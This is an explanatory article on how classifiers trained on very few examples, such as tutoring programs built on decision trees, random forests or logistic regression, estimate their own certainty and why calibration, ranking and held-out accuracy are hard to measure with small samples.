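# Can a Model Trained on Few Examples Estimate Its Own Accuracy?

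## What does it mean for certainty to track accuracy?

Programs that sort inputs into classes usually attach a certainty to each answer, which is an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. A spam filter, for example, might classify a message as junk with 95% certainty. With thousands of examples to learn from, a program's makers can set some aside and check how often answers given with 95% certainty are right. With only thirty, they mostly can't, and the certainty may be the only sign of how well the program has learned. Whether that certainty can be trusted, and above all whether higher certainty means higher accuracy, depends as much on the small amount of data as on the particular program.

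*AI2T* (Weitekamp, Harpstead and Koedinger, 2024) describes a program that a teacher can train to tutor a subject, such as fractions, without writing code. The teacher works through a problem or two on screen, then the program attempts the next ones, showing a percentage beside each step it proposes. The teacher marks each step right or wrong. After ten or twenty problems, the teacher has to decide whether the program has learned enough.

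The program rates steps on a scale from −100% (certainly wrong) to 100% (certainly right), so its ratings are not quite probabilities. One screenshot shows the program just after the teacher has demonstrated two steps of 4/5 × 8/3. It proposes two more steps, both rated 97% and both wrong. A teacher who trusted those ratings would stop teaching far too early. Another screenshot shows the start of 1/9 + 1/3, where the program rates the correct step at 66% and a wrong one, which would multiply the numerators, at 49%. The correct step has the higher rating here, though 66% is only weak support for it.

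### Training data, held-out data and decision trees

A program of this kind is a classifier, which means it assigns a label to each input. Here the input is a proposed step, described by features such as whether the two denominators match, and the label is "correct" or "incorrect". The program learns from a training set of labelled examples. It could score well on those examples by memorising them, so a fair test uses a held-out set of labelled inputs that were not used in training. The share of these it labels correctly is its held-out accuracy. In their simulations, Weitekamp and colleagues scored each program on 100 held-out problems, but a real teacher seldom has such a set.

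Much of the work on small data uses decision trees, which sort examples by a series of yes-or-no splits. *STAND* (Weitekamp, Smith and colleagues, 2024) works through a tree grown on seven examples with seven features each. The tree splits on feature 4 first. Three examples have that feature and all three are positive, so that branch ends in a leaf. The other four are mixed, so the tree splits them again on feature 3. The learner chose feature 4 at random from three features that would have made about equally good first splits.

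A new input follows the splits down to a leaf. The predicted probability of a label is usually the share of training examples in that leaf with that label. Three positives out of three give 100%, even though three examples are little evidence for that much certainty. With two classes, if the predicted probability of "correct" is *p*, the certainty is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

### Level, ordering and movement

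A model's certainty can be judged in three ways. It is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that, for example, about 80% of predictions made at 80% certainty are correct. It ranks predictions well if correct ones get higher certainty than incorrect ones. It tracks accuracy if it rises and falls with held-out accuracy as the model receives more training examples.

The invented figures below show ten held-out inputs before and after a model learns from one more example.

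| Held-out input | Certainty before | Prediction before | Certainty after | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | right | 99% | right |
| 2 | 60% | right | 99% | right |
| 3 | 60% | right | 98% | right |
| 4 | 60% | right | 98% | right |
| 5 | 60% | right | 97% | right |
| 6 | 60% | right | 92% | wrong |
| 7 | 60% | wrong | 97% | right |
| 8 | 60% | wrong | 96% | right |
| 9 | 60% | wrong | 96% | right |
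| 10 | 60% | wrong | 90% | wrong |
| Overall | 60% on average | 6 of 10 right | 96% on average | 8 of 10 right |

Before the new example, the level is correct, since the model is 60% certain and right 60% of the time, but the ordering gives no information because every input gets the same certainty. Afterwards the ordering is perfect: even the least certain of the right predictions, at 96%, is above both wrong ones. However, the model is now over-confident, with an average certainty of 96% and an accuracy of 80%. The movement was in the right direction, as certainty and accuracy both rose.

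Certainty can also fail to track accuracy even when every right prediction is more certain than every wrong one. Suppose the same example had left the eight right predictions at 58% certainty and the two wrong ones at 52%. Accuracy would still have risen from 60% to 80%, but average certainty would have fallen to 57%, and a teacher who looked only at certainty would have concluded that the example made the model worse.

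If a model is calibrated at every stage of training, its average certainty equals its accuracy at every stage, apart from chance variation in which inputs land in the held-out set, so the two must move together. But a model can track its accuracy perfectly without ever being calibrated, for example if its certainty is always 15 points too high. Which property matters depends on the decision. Ordering is enough to pick the step that most needs checking, and tracking is enough to tell whether the last ten minutes of teaching helped. Deciding to stop also requires certainty to be at the right level, at least near the top of the scale.

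Averages can also improve while the model does worse on individual inputs. On input 6, the model went from being right with 60% certainty to being wrong with 92% certainty, even though the totals improved. Some papers therefore count changes input by input. Productive monotonicity, for example, is the share of certainty changes that move toward the correct label.

Two models can be about equally good at ordering and still differ in level, as a large test in medicine showed. Medical statisticians rank patients by risk of disease, where the table ranked answers by their chance of being right. They usually measure ordering by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the share of pairs, one patient with the disease and one without, in which the model gives the patient with the disease the higher risk. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon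 and colleagues, 2019) cites a test of two models of heart-disease risk on two million British patients. QRISK2 scored 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, a negligible difference, but NICE Framingham's predicted risks were too high. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

A measure that depends only on the order of a model's probabilities cannot detect whether they are too high or too low. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, even though no patient would then qualify for advanced surgery.

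### Scores that combine level and ordering

For held-out inputs numbered 1 to *n*, let *c* be the certainty of each prediction and let *r* be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared gap between them:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - r_i)^2$$

The log loss replaces the square with a logarithm:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r_i \ln c_i + (1-r_i)\ln(1-c_i)\right]$$

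Lower is better for both scores. Most texts write them using the predicted probability of one named class and the true label, which gives the same result when there are two classes. Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best score on average, so exaggerated probabilities don't improve a model's average score.

The Brier score and log loss don't measure calibration alone. The Brier score reflects both level and ordering, according to *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026). In the table, the Brier score improved from 0.24 to 0.17 and the log loss from 0.67 to 0.50, even though the level got much worse, because the gain in accuracy and ordering outweighed the damage. A better Brier score therefore doesn't show that a model's percentages match its accuracy.

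Either score can be split into its parts. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) does this for XGBoost, a widely used program that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the combined errors of the earlier trees. XGBoost ordered cases slightly worse than the logistic regression models but had a better log loss, and the split showed that this advantage came from much better calibration.

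The two scores also penalize mistakes made with high certainty differently, and *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns that the logarithmic score is more sensitive to them. A wrong prediction at 90% certainty adds 0.81 to the Brier sum and 2.3 to the log-loss sum. At 99% it adds 0.98 and 4.6, and at 100% it adds 1 and infinity. Since a leaf with three training examples can easily produce a certainty of 100%, a single held-out input can make a small-data model's log loss infinite.

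### Measures of level alone

The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts predictions into *K* bins by certainty and compares each bin's average certainty with the share of its predictions that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\left|\bar{c}_k - \bar{r}_k\right|$$

Here *n*ₖ is the number of predictions in bin *k*, and the bars mark averages within the bin. With bins ten percentage points wide, the table's ECE worsens from 0 to 0.16, while the Brier score improves. ECE also depends on where the bins are divided. A cut at 94% would separate the right predictions from the wrong ones and raise the 0.16 to 0.20.

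A worse defect of the ECE is that it tends to be too high on small test sets. If a perfectly calibrated model has five predictions at 90% in a bin, the closest the bin's accuracy can come to 90% is 80% or 100%, so the bin shows a gap of at least ten points. Because the formula takes absolute values, gaps in one direction never cancel gaps in the other. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a model whose certainties were exactly right by construction, drew 200 predictions from it, and repeated this a million times. The measured error was systematically large. They also found that with fewer than 500 test cases, only a miscalibration above 10% can be detected reliably, and that detecting one of 2% takes more than 10,000.

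Binning can also understate calibration error when it averages an over-confident region with an under-confident one. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) treats the error from binning and the error from finite data separately. If two learners differ by a few points of ECE on a hundred held-out inputs, the difference may well be due to estimation error.

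The calibration slope asks less of the data. It works on log-odds, where the log-odds (or logit) of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and fits a straight line from the predicted log-odds to the log-odds of the actual outcome *y*:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(y=1) = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(p)$$

The slope β is ideally 1. A value below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a value above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The intercept α shifts all the log-odds up or down. If α is 0 and β is 0.5, a prediction of 90% (odds of nine to one) should have been 75% (three to one), and a prediction of 10% should have been 25%.

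Calibration slopes well below 1 are common. *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models* reports an average slope of 0.41 across models for 18 respiratory pathogens. The models could rank patients, but their Brier score was almost the same as if they had predicted each pathogen's prevalence for every patient.

For small test sets, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope, since a full curve of certainty against frequency needs about 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without. Even the slope estimate can be very imprecise. *First-Trimester Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Risk Prediction with Machine Learning Techniques* reports a slope of 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 1.09, on a test set of 160 women, 23 of whom had the condition. At the low end of that interval the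 predictions would be almost all noise, and at the high end they would be slightly too modest.

### Precision at a given certainty

The teacher in the fractions case sees only the steps that the program proposes, so the natural measure is precision: of the steps proposed as correct with a certainty in some range, the share that really are correct. For a threshold *a*,

$$\text{Precision}(a) = \frac{\text{correct steps proposed with certainty} \geq a}{\text{all steps proposed with certainty} \geq a}$$

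In the AI2T simulations, Weitekamp and colleagues computed this for several learners, including a random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random resamples of the training data. On multi-column addition, 97.15% of the forest's proposals with certainty of 90% or above were correct, but only 94.79% of those with certainty of exactly 100% were. So at the top of the scale, where a teacher would look, the forest's most certain proposals were less reliable than those just below them.

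Precision does not account for correct steps that the program never proposes, or for how often certainty reaches the range in question. A program that reached 100% certainty only once in a hundred problems, and was right that time, would have perfect precision at that level.

### How few is "very few"?

"Very few examples" here means from about ten to a few hundred, and results change a good deal across that range. Near the bottom of it, Weitekamp and colleagues report that STAND, a learner that keeps all the nearly best trees instead of choosing one, passed 99% held-out accuracy after 25 examples on each of three teaching tasks. On a harder artificial task with 400 features, STAND reached 92.8% after 100 examples, while a random forest reached only 56.2%. The order reversed on six standard datasets of 101 to 958 records, with four-fifths of each used for training: the forest averaged 88.2%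 and the better version of STAND 87.3%. Sample size doesn't fully explain the reversal, because most of those datasets are noisy and the teaching tasks are not, but a ranking found at one end of the range can't be assumed to hold at the other.

The number of training examples can also mislead, because a model has to learn about a rare event largely from the few examples in which it occurs. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients whose true risks were known and fitted a form of logistic regression designed to stay stable when events are scarce. With 200 training patients and an event rate of 10%, the model had a median calibration slope between 0.72 and 0.75, so it was clearly over-confident. With 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, which is six patients with the event, the median slope fell to 0.53 in the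 simplest scenario.

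## Why is certainty hard to get right from a few examples?

Small samples distort certainty in several ways. Some distortions affect any count from a small sample, such as the 100% certainty a decision tree gives when a leaf holds only three examples, all positive. Others come from how a learner searches for a rule or fits its weights. A small sample also leaves few labelled cases for checking the result.

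### Raw frequencies and Laplace's rule

If half the inputs that reach a leaf are positive, three examples will still all be positive one time in eight. The one-sided 95% lower limit is the lowest true rate that would produce three out of three at least 5% of the time. Here it is the cube root of 0.05, or about 37%. So an observed rate of 100% from three examples is compatible with a true rate well below one half.

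Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a less extreme estimate in the 18th century. Call the unknown rate *p*, and suppose that before any data arrive every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *s* successes in *n* trials, each value of *p* gets a weight proportional to the probability it gave to those results, which is *p*ˢ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ˢ. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the weighted average of *p*:

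$$\Pr(\text{next success}) = \frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp} = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

For three successes in three trials, the top integral is 1/5 and the bottom one is 1/4, which gives 4/5, or 80%. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data and then taking the raw frequency gives the same result.

| Successes without a failure | Raw frequency | Laplace's rule | 95% lower limit |
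|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 80.0% | 36.8% |
| 10 | 100% | 91.7% | 74.1% |
| 30 | 100% | 96.9% | 90.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

The raw frequency is 100% in every row, so it is the same for three examples as for a hundred. Laplace's estimate rises with the evidence, but its level depends on the starting assumption. Suppose nine leaves in ten are pure and the tenth has a true rate of 50%. Then three out of three justifies a certainty of about 99%. If half the leaves have a true rate of 50% and the other half 70%, the same result justifies only about 65%. A learner can't tell much from three examples about which of these cases it is in.

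Certainty has a further upward bias because it is always the share of the more frequent label. If a leaf's labels are fair coin flips, three examples must split either 3–0 or 2–1, so certainty is either 100% or 67% and averages 75%. The average falls to 62% with 10 examples in the leaf, 57% with 30 and 54% with 100, while accuracy on new inputs stays at 50%.

### Many rules fit a small sample

Laplace's calculation treats the leaf as fixed. But a learner usually searches through many rules and keeps one because it fits well, and with few examples, many wrong rules fit perfectly.

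We can count this in an invented case. An input is positive exactly when one particular feature is present. The data also contain 400 irrelevant features, each present at random with even odds. The learner considers every rule of the form "positive when A is present" or "positive when A and B are both present", 80,601 rules in all. The learner has ten training examples, five positive and five negative.

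A single irrelevant feature matches all ten labels with probability 1/1,024, so on average 0.4 of the 400 will. A pair of irrelevant features fits if both are present in every positive example (probability 1/4 each time) and never both present in a negative one (3/4 each time). Each pair has a (3/16)⁵ chance of fitting, about 1 in 4,300, and there are 79,800 pairs, so on average 18.5 of them fit. The true feature paired with an irrelevant one is correct on every negative example, so it fits whenever the irrelevant feature is present in all five positives. That adds an average of 12.5 rules, for a total of about 31 wrong rules with perfect training scores.

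The table repeats the calculation for other sample sizes, always with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The calculation assumes the learner picks at random from the rules that fit the examples, including the true one.

| Training examples | Wrong rules that fit, on average | Accuracy on new inputs | Raw certainty | Certainty by Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 582 | 52% | 100% | 80% |
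| 10 | 31 | 62% | 100% | 86% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 96% | 100% | 92% |

Raw certainty stays at 100% while accuracy goes from little better than guessing to nearly perfect. Laplace's rule does better because its certainty rises with accuracy, but that certainty is 28 points too high after six examples and slightly too low after twenty. Laplace's rule adjusts for the small number of examples behind the chosen rule, but it does not account for the 80,600 other rules the learner could have chosen.

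After six examples, the rules that fit them disagree about most new inputs. If a learner outputs only one of those rules, its output doesn't show this disagreement. Researchers call the full set of fitting rules the version space, and some learners, including STAND, base their certainty on how much the rules they keep agree.

### Separation in logistic regression

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to get the log-odds of a positive label. Training looks for the weights that make the training labels as probable as possible, but with few examples this search can fail to converge.

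For example, a model might be trained on four examples with one feature each. The examples with values −2 and −1 are labeled negative, and those with values 1 and 2 are labeled positive. A new input has the value 0.5.

| Weight | Probability the model gives to the four labels | Certainty that the new input is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 62% |
| 5 | 98.7% | 92% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 99.3% |

A larger weight always fits better, so no finite weight is best. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) explains that this happens whenever some linear boundary puts every training example on its correct side, a condition known as separation. Software still returns a finite weight because it stops after some number of steps or penalizes large weights. The certainty for the new input then depends heavily on the stopping rule or the penalty,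 since the four examples alone would allow either 62% or 99%.

Separation is common in small samples even when there is nothing to learn. Thomas Cover worked out in the 1960s how often it happens when the labels are coin flips. For *n* examples with *d* numerical features in general position (no accidental alignments) and a boundary through the origin, the probability is

$$\Pr(\text{separation}) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

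With 20 examples, this gives 1% for 5 features, 50% for 10 and 99% for 15. As the numbers of examples and features grow, the rise from near 0% to near 100% becomes abrupt, at one feature for every two examples.

Candès and Sur extended the result to labels that depend on the features, assuming the features are normally distributed. Separation is more likely when the features predict the labels or when the classes are imbalanced. If 90% of the labels are the same and the features carry no information about them, the threshold drops from one feature per two examples to about one per four. In simulations with 4,000 examples, a finite fit existed in every run below 0.24 features per example and in none above 0.28. Small samples have no such sharp boundary, as the figures for 20 examples show, but class imbalance makes separation more likely there too.

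A stronger signal makes it easier to find the direction of the boundary, which is all that classification requires, but harder to find the size of the weights, which sets the certainty. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, proved that, for normally distributed features, the number of examples needed for a finite fit grows in proportion to the number of features times the strength of the signal. An easy task with few examples can therefore produce a model that classifies well but gives badly inflated percentages. Chardon and colleagues found that, with yes-or-no features, the number of examples needed also depends strongly on which features carry the signal, so the normal-distribution results may not transfer to data like the tutoring tasks.

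### Over-confidence without separation

Logistic regression is over-confident even when it has too few parameters to memorise its training data, according to Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*. Having enough parameters to memorise the data is a common explanation of over-confidence. They assumed nearly ideal conditions: normally distributed features, labels generated by a logistic model, and many more examples than features. They used no penalty on the weights, and let the number of examples *n* and the number of features *d* grow in a fixed ratio.

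Under these assumptions, every predicted probability above 50% is too high, and by symmetry every one below 50% is too low. When *d*/*n* is small, the gap is roughly proportional to *d*/*n*, so doubling the number of examples while keeping the same features roughly halves the gap.

The reason lies in two errors in the fitted weights. Write *w* for the true list of weights and *ŵ* for the fitted one, and think of each as an arrow. The fitted arrow points slightly off course, at an angle θ to the true one, and it is usually too long, partly because noise adds a little length along every feature. When the model predicts a probability *p*, the true frequency is

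$$\mathbb{E}_Z\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w\rVert}{\lVert \hat w\rVert}\cos\theta\cdot\text{logit}(p) + \sin\theta\,\lVert w\rVert\,Z\right)\right]$$

Here σ turns log-odds into a probability, the double bars mean length, and *Z* is a standard normal variable that stands for whatever the fitted direction misses. The factor in front of logit(*p*) shrinks the predicted log-odds, much as a calibration slope below 1 does. If the true length is 1, the fitted length is 1.5 and the cosine of the angle is 0.9, then the factor is 0.6, and predictions of 90% come true about 78% of the time.

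In simulations with 100 features, Bai and colleagues found over-confidence at every sample size from 10,000 examples down to 400, and the measured gaps nearly matched the theoretical ones. Logistic regression on 25,000 small photographs, with 3,072 features each, was also over-confident, although images don't meet the theory's assumptions. Neither experiment tested a learner with thirty examples, but the gaps grow as *d*/*n* rises toward separation, where certainty approaches 100% regardless of accuracy.

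A penalty on large weights generally reduces over-confidence, but the penalty that gives the best accuracy may not give the best calibration. If *d* stays fixed while *n* grows without limit, over-confidence and under-confidence become about equally likely. Bai and colleagues also built a model of a different shape that is under-confident, but only for predictions between 50% and 51%.

In theory, a model's certainty can fall as its accuracy improves. With few training examples, a logistic regression without a penalty can separate the classes perfectly, which pushes its certainty near 100% even though its accuracy on new examples is poor. As examples are added, its accuracy improves and its inflated certainty falls.

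### The error bars of a held-out test

The obvious remedy is to measure accuracy on held-out cases and disregard the model's own percentages. But a test on few cases is itself imprecise. If the true accuracy is *a* and the test has *m* cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}$$

If a model gets 90% accuracy on 30 test cases, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points. The 95% error bar is 1.96 times as wide, or about 11 points either way. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 380 cases. With 30 cases, a five-point improvement is only one or two more correct answers, so the test can't show whether the last few training examples helped.

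The formula also fails near the top of the scale, where a score of 90% plus a margin of 11 points exceeds 100%. A better approximation, the Wilson interval, runs from 74% to 97% when 27 of 30 answers are right. Another popular method, the bootstrap, draws new test sets at random from the original one and measures how much the score varies. If all 30 answers are right, every redrawn set is also perfect, and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by applying Laplace's device to the test set, adding imaginary cases to the counts.

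Holding out cases for testing also leaves fewer for training. If a teacher has 40 labelled problems and sets aside 30 for testing, only 10 are left for training. The test then estimates the model's accuracy to within 11 points, but that model is much weaker than one trained on all 40 would be.

### Cross-validation in small samples

Cross-validation uses every example for both training and testing. It splits the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each part has been the test set.

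In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) simulated two-class data on which a linear classifier gets about 75% right, then compared the classifier's cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. Together with experiments on brain images, the simulations gave 90% error bars of about 15 points either way for 30 examples, 10 for 100, 6 for 300 and 3 for 1,000. The errors were about the same when he replaced the trained classifier with the best possible one, fixed in advance, so most of the error came from the small number of test cases and little from unstable training.

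The usual error bar on cross-validation makes this uncertainty hard to notice. Researchers often compute the error bar from the spread of scores across rounds, as if each round were a separate experiment, but the rounds share most of their data. In Varoquaux's simulations with 30 examples and 50 random splits, this method gave an error bar of 3.4 points when the real one was 15.3.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found the same problem in about 1,800 real datasets. Nominal 95% intervals, computed in the usual way from five rounds, contained the value measured on separate data only 55% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates the failure, because the separate data were the other half of each dataset. This made the reference value about as noisy as the estimate, so even a correct 95% interval would have contained it only about 83% of the time. Roth measured AUROC, not accuracy,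 and half the datasets had more than 1,900 rows, so the result isn't specific to small samples.

Nested cross-validation, which runs a second cross-validation inside each training portion, can produce better intervals. In the tests of *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024), its intervals had good coverage with 100 and 500 examples and were if anything slightly too wide. Such intervals reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but they don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few test cases.

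Large errors are especially dangerous when someone compares several methods and reports the best. Varoquaux scrambled the labels of a brain-imaging dataset so that the expected accuracy was 50%, then ran almost 50 standard variants of the analysis. The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all twelve recording sessions, but one variant reached 71% with only four.

*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for cross-validation that repeats its random splits many times. It measures the benefit as how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally precise score. In simulations with 1,000 training examples and a fifth of the data held out each time, 200 splits gave the same precision as a test set about 5 times larger for the most stable learners and up to 15 times larger for an unstable one. Testing on the whole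 sample once should give a factor of 5. Larger factors are possible because the individual errors of many different fitted models partly cancel out.

Eve and colleagues found that the benefit was smaller with very few labels. Between 5 and 100 labels, going from 5 splits to 20 still helped every learner they tested, by a factor of 1.1 to 2. Repeated splitting is therefore worth doing, but it won't make an estimate from thirty examples as precise as one from several hundred. It also put competing learners in the right order more often, though a significance test within a single study still usually failed to confirm the difference.

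Cross-validation also estimates something slightly different from what the teacher needs, because it averages over models trained on parts of the data, whereas the teacher will use one model trained on all of it. In *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, Luo and Barber (2024) distinguish a learning algorithm's average performance from the performance of one fitted model. They proved that a test which can only run the algorithm and observe the results can't reliably establish its average performance at a given training size unless the available data are many times larger than that size. Their proof concerns guarantees that hold for any data and any algorithm, so it doesn't contradict the gains in precision that Eve and colleagues measured. Evaluating one fitted model is much easier, but it requires a reasonably large held-out set, which the teacher doesn't have.

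### What an estimate without extra labels would offer

Random forests provide an accuracy estimate that needs no separate test set. Each tree trains on a resample that leaves out any given example about 37% of the time. The trees trained without an example can vote on it, and the out-of-bag error is the share of examples on which that vote is wrong. *Confidence intervals for the random forest generalization error* (Marques, 2021) shows how to turn this error into an interval without retraining. In simulated classification tasks with 500 and 1,000 examples, the 95% intervals contained the true error about 94% of the time. But with 30 examples, the estimate is based on only 30 labels, so it has the same error bar of roughly 11 points as a held-out test of that size. It is also a single figure for the whole forest, so the teacher can't use it to decide which of the next steps needs checking.

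A certainty attached to each prediction could do both jobs, because it can be computed on unlabelled inputs. These are often plentiful. A tutoring program, for example, can generate any number of fractions problems. If certainties typically vary by 15 points from one input to the next, their average over 1,000 unlabelled problems has a sampling error of about one point either way. More problems would shrink that error further but would not reduce over-confidence. If the over-confidence were constant, the teacher could still see whether the model was improving, but in the examples above it changes with the amount of data the model has seen.

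## How do random forests and gradient-boosted trees compute certainty, and what do few examples do to it?

Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the two most common ways of combining decision trees. Both add up the outputs of many trees, and XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* describes them as the same kind of model trained differently. Because of that difference in training, a forest's certainty percentage is roughly the share of separately grown trees that agree, while a boosted model's comes from a sum of many small corrections.

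### From leaves to a forest's percentage

Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues explain in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* (2024) how a random forest grows each tree. It draws a resample of the training set with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. It then grows a tree on the resample, considering only a random subset of the features at each split, usually about the square root of the total number of features. Splitting stops when the groups reach a minimum size or contain only one label.

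To rate a new input *x*, the forest finds the leaf that *x* reaches in each of its *T* trees. If that leaf of tree *t* holds *n*ₜ examples, of which *n*ₜ⁺ are positive, the probability of a positive label is the average share:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{n_t^{+}(x)}{n_t(x)}$$

Some programs count votes instead, with each tree voting for the majority label in its leaf. The two methods can give very different results. If the positive shares in five trees' leaves are 60%, 60%, 60%, 60% and 10%, the average is 50%, but four of the five trees vote positive, which gives 80%.

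The difference disappears when the trees are fully grown, which is the default in several popular packages. Trees are then split until nearly every leaf has a single label, so each tree's output is 0% or 100% and the forest's certainty comes entirely from disagreement between trees. The trees disagree because of the resampling and the random choice of features, neither of which comes from a probability model of the data. Barreñada and colleagues call how forests generate probabilities "very ad hoc".

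The choice of features matters most when few of them are useful. In the invented case from the previous section, one feature decides the label and 400 others are irrelevant. A forest that considers 20 features at each split has the right one available for the first split in only 5% of its trees. The other 95% have to start with an irrelevant feature, and with ten examples there is little left to split afterwards. Most of the votes are then close to random, so certainty stays low even though a perfect rule exists. This may partly explain why the forest did so badly on the 400-feature task in the STAND paper.

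### What happens to one decisive example

Teachers often add an example because it is an exception to what the program has learned so far. In a forest, many trees never receive it. Each draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/*n*, and a resample has *n* draws, so the example is missing from a tree with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n}$$

This is 35% for 10 examples, 36% for 30, and approaches 1/*e*, or 37%, as *n* grows.

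Suppose a teacher has marked 30 steps and only one of them shows the exception, a step that looks correct but is wrong. Trees trained without that example had only correct steps of this kind to learn from, so they classify it as correct. Even if all the other trees learn the exception, the forest's certainty that the step is wrong can't exceed 64%. This limit applies even to the step the teacher marked, and adding more trees doesn't raise it.

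| Copies of the exception among 30 examples | Trees without it | Highest certainty on it | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 64% | 67% |
| 2 | 13% | 87% | 75% |
| 3 | 4% | 96% | 80% |

So resampling has the useful side effect of keeping certainty low when the evidence is a single example. But with three copies the limit is already 96%, well above the 80% that Laplace's rule would give. Certainty will usually be lower than these limits on new steps that show the same exception, because each tree can isolate one odd example by any of several features, and many of those features won't matter in the next problem.

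The same mechanism makes a forest look under-confident on its own training data. About 63% of the trees have trained on a typical training example and predict it almost perfectly, while the other 37% pull the average toward the middle. Barreñada and colleagues simulated 192 scenarios and found median calibration slopes between 1.10 and 19.4 on the training data. The training slope was almost unrelated to the slope on new data, with a rank correlation of −0.11, so it can't replace a held-out test.

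### Noise from refitting

A forest that retrains after every new example also draws new random numbers, and these change its certainty even when the example taught it nothing. For fully grown trees the size of this effect is easy to work out. If each tree votes yes with probability *q*, independently of the others once the training data are fixed, the share of *T* trees that vote yes has a standard deviation of

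$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{T}}$$

With 100 trees and *q* at 50%, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points. The difference between two refits has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 7 points, so about one refit in three will move a step's rating by more than 7 points with no new information. At *q* = 90%, the standard deviation of the difference is still about 4 points.

More trees reduce the noise, but slowly. Barreñada and colleagues cite earlier work that found 250 to 500 trees are enough for most applications. With 500 trees, two refits still differ by about 3 points when the vote is evenly split, and reducing that to 1 point takes 5,000 trees. This noise hardly affects accuracy, since only inputs near 50% change their label, but it matters a good deal to a teacher watching whether a rating rose or fell. If an example has no real effect on some input, noise is as likely to move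 the rating toward the correct label as away from it.

Fixing the random seed, so that the program uses the same sequence of random numbers every time, makes two refits on the same data identical, but it doesn't remove the noise once the training set has grown. A common way to pick an example is to multiply a random number between 0 and 1 by the number of examples and round down. With this method, 0.95 gives example 28 in a set of 30 (counting from 0), but example 29 in a set of 31. On average, exactly half the draws give a different example after one addition, whatever the size of the set. Other routines may preserve more of the old resample, but as soon as one tree splits differently, the random choices of features that follow no longer match those in the old fit.

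Choosing the number of copies separately for each example in each tree would avoid most of this. Adding a new example would then leave the old counts unchanged, so only trees that received a copy of the new example could change.

### How well calibrated are forests with 200 examples?

For the simulations, Barreñada and colleagues generated data from logistic models in which 20% of cases were positive. They varied the number and type of features, the correlations between them and the strength of the signal, which gave 48 kinds of data. For each kind, they drew 1,000 training sets of 200 examples and another 1,000 of 4,000 examples. They grew forests of 500 trees with a minimum node size of 2 or 20 and tested each forest on 100,000 new cases. Judging by the training scores and the paper's text, the labels for the two node sizes appear to be swapped in the detailed results, so the figures here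 follow the text.

The table shows the median calibration slope on new data for forests with the smaller node size, in scenarios with uncorrelated, equally important features. The true AUROC is the AUROC of the real probabilities, so it measures how predictable the outcome is.

| Features | True AUROC | Slope with 200 examples | Slope with 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 continuous | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
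| 4 continuous | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 16 continuous | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| 16 continuous | 0.90 | 1.46 | 2.06 |
| 16 binary | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 16 binary | 0.90 | 1.52 | 1.46 |

With 200 examples and the smaller nodes, whether forests were over-confident or under-confident depended mostly on the strength of the signal. They were over-confident in all 24 scenarios with a true AUROC of 0.75, and under-confident in 18 of the 24 with a true AUROC of 0.90. Logistic regression without a penalty shows the reverse pattern.

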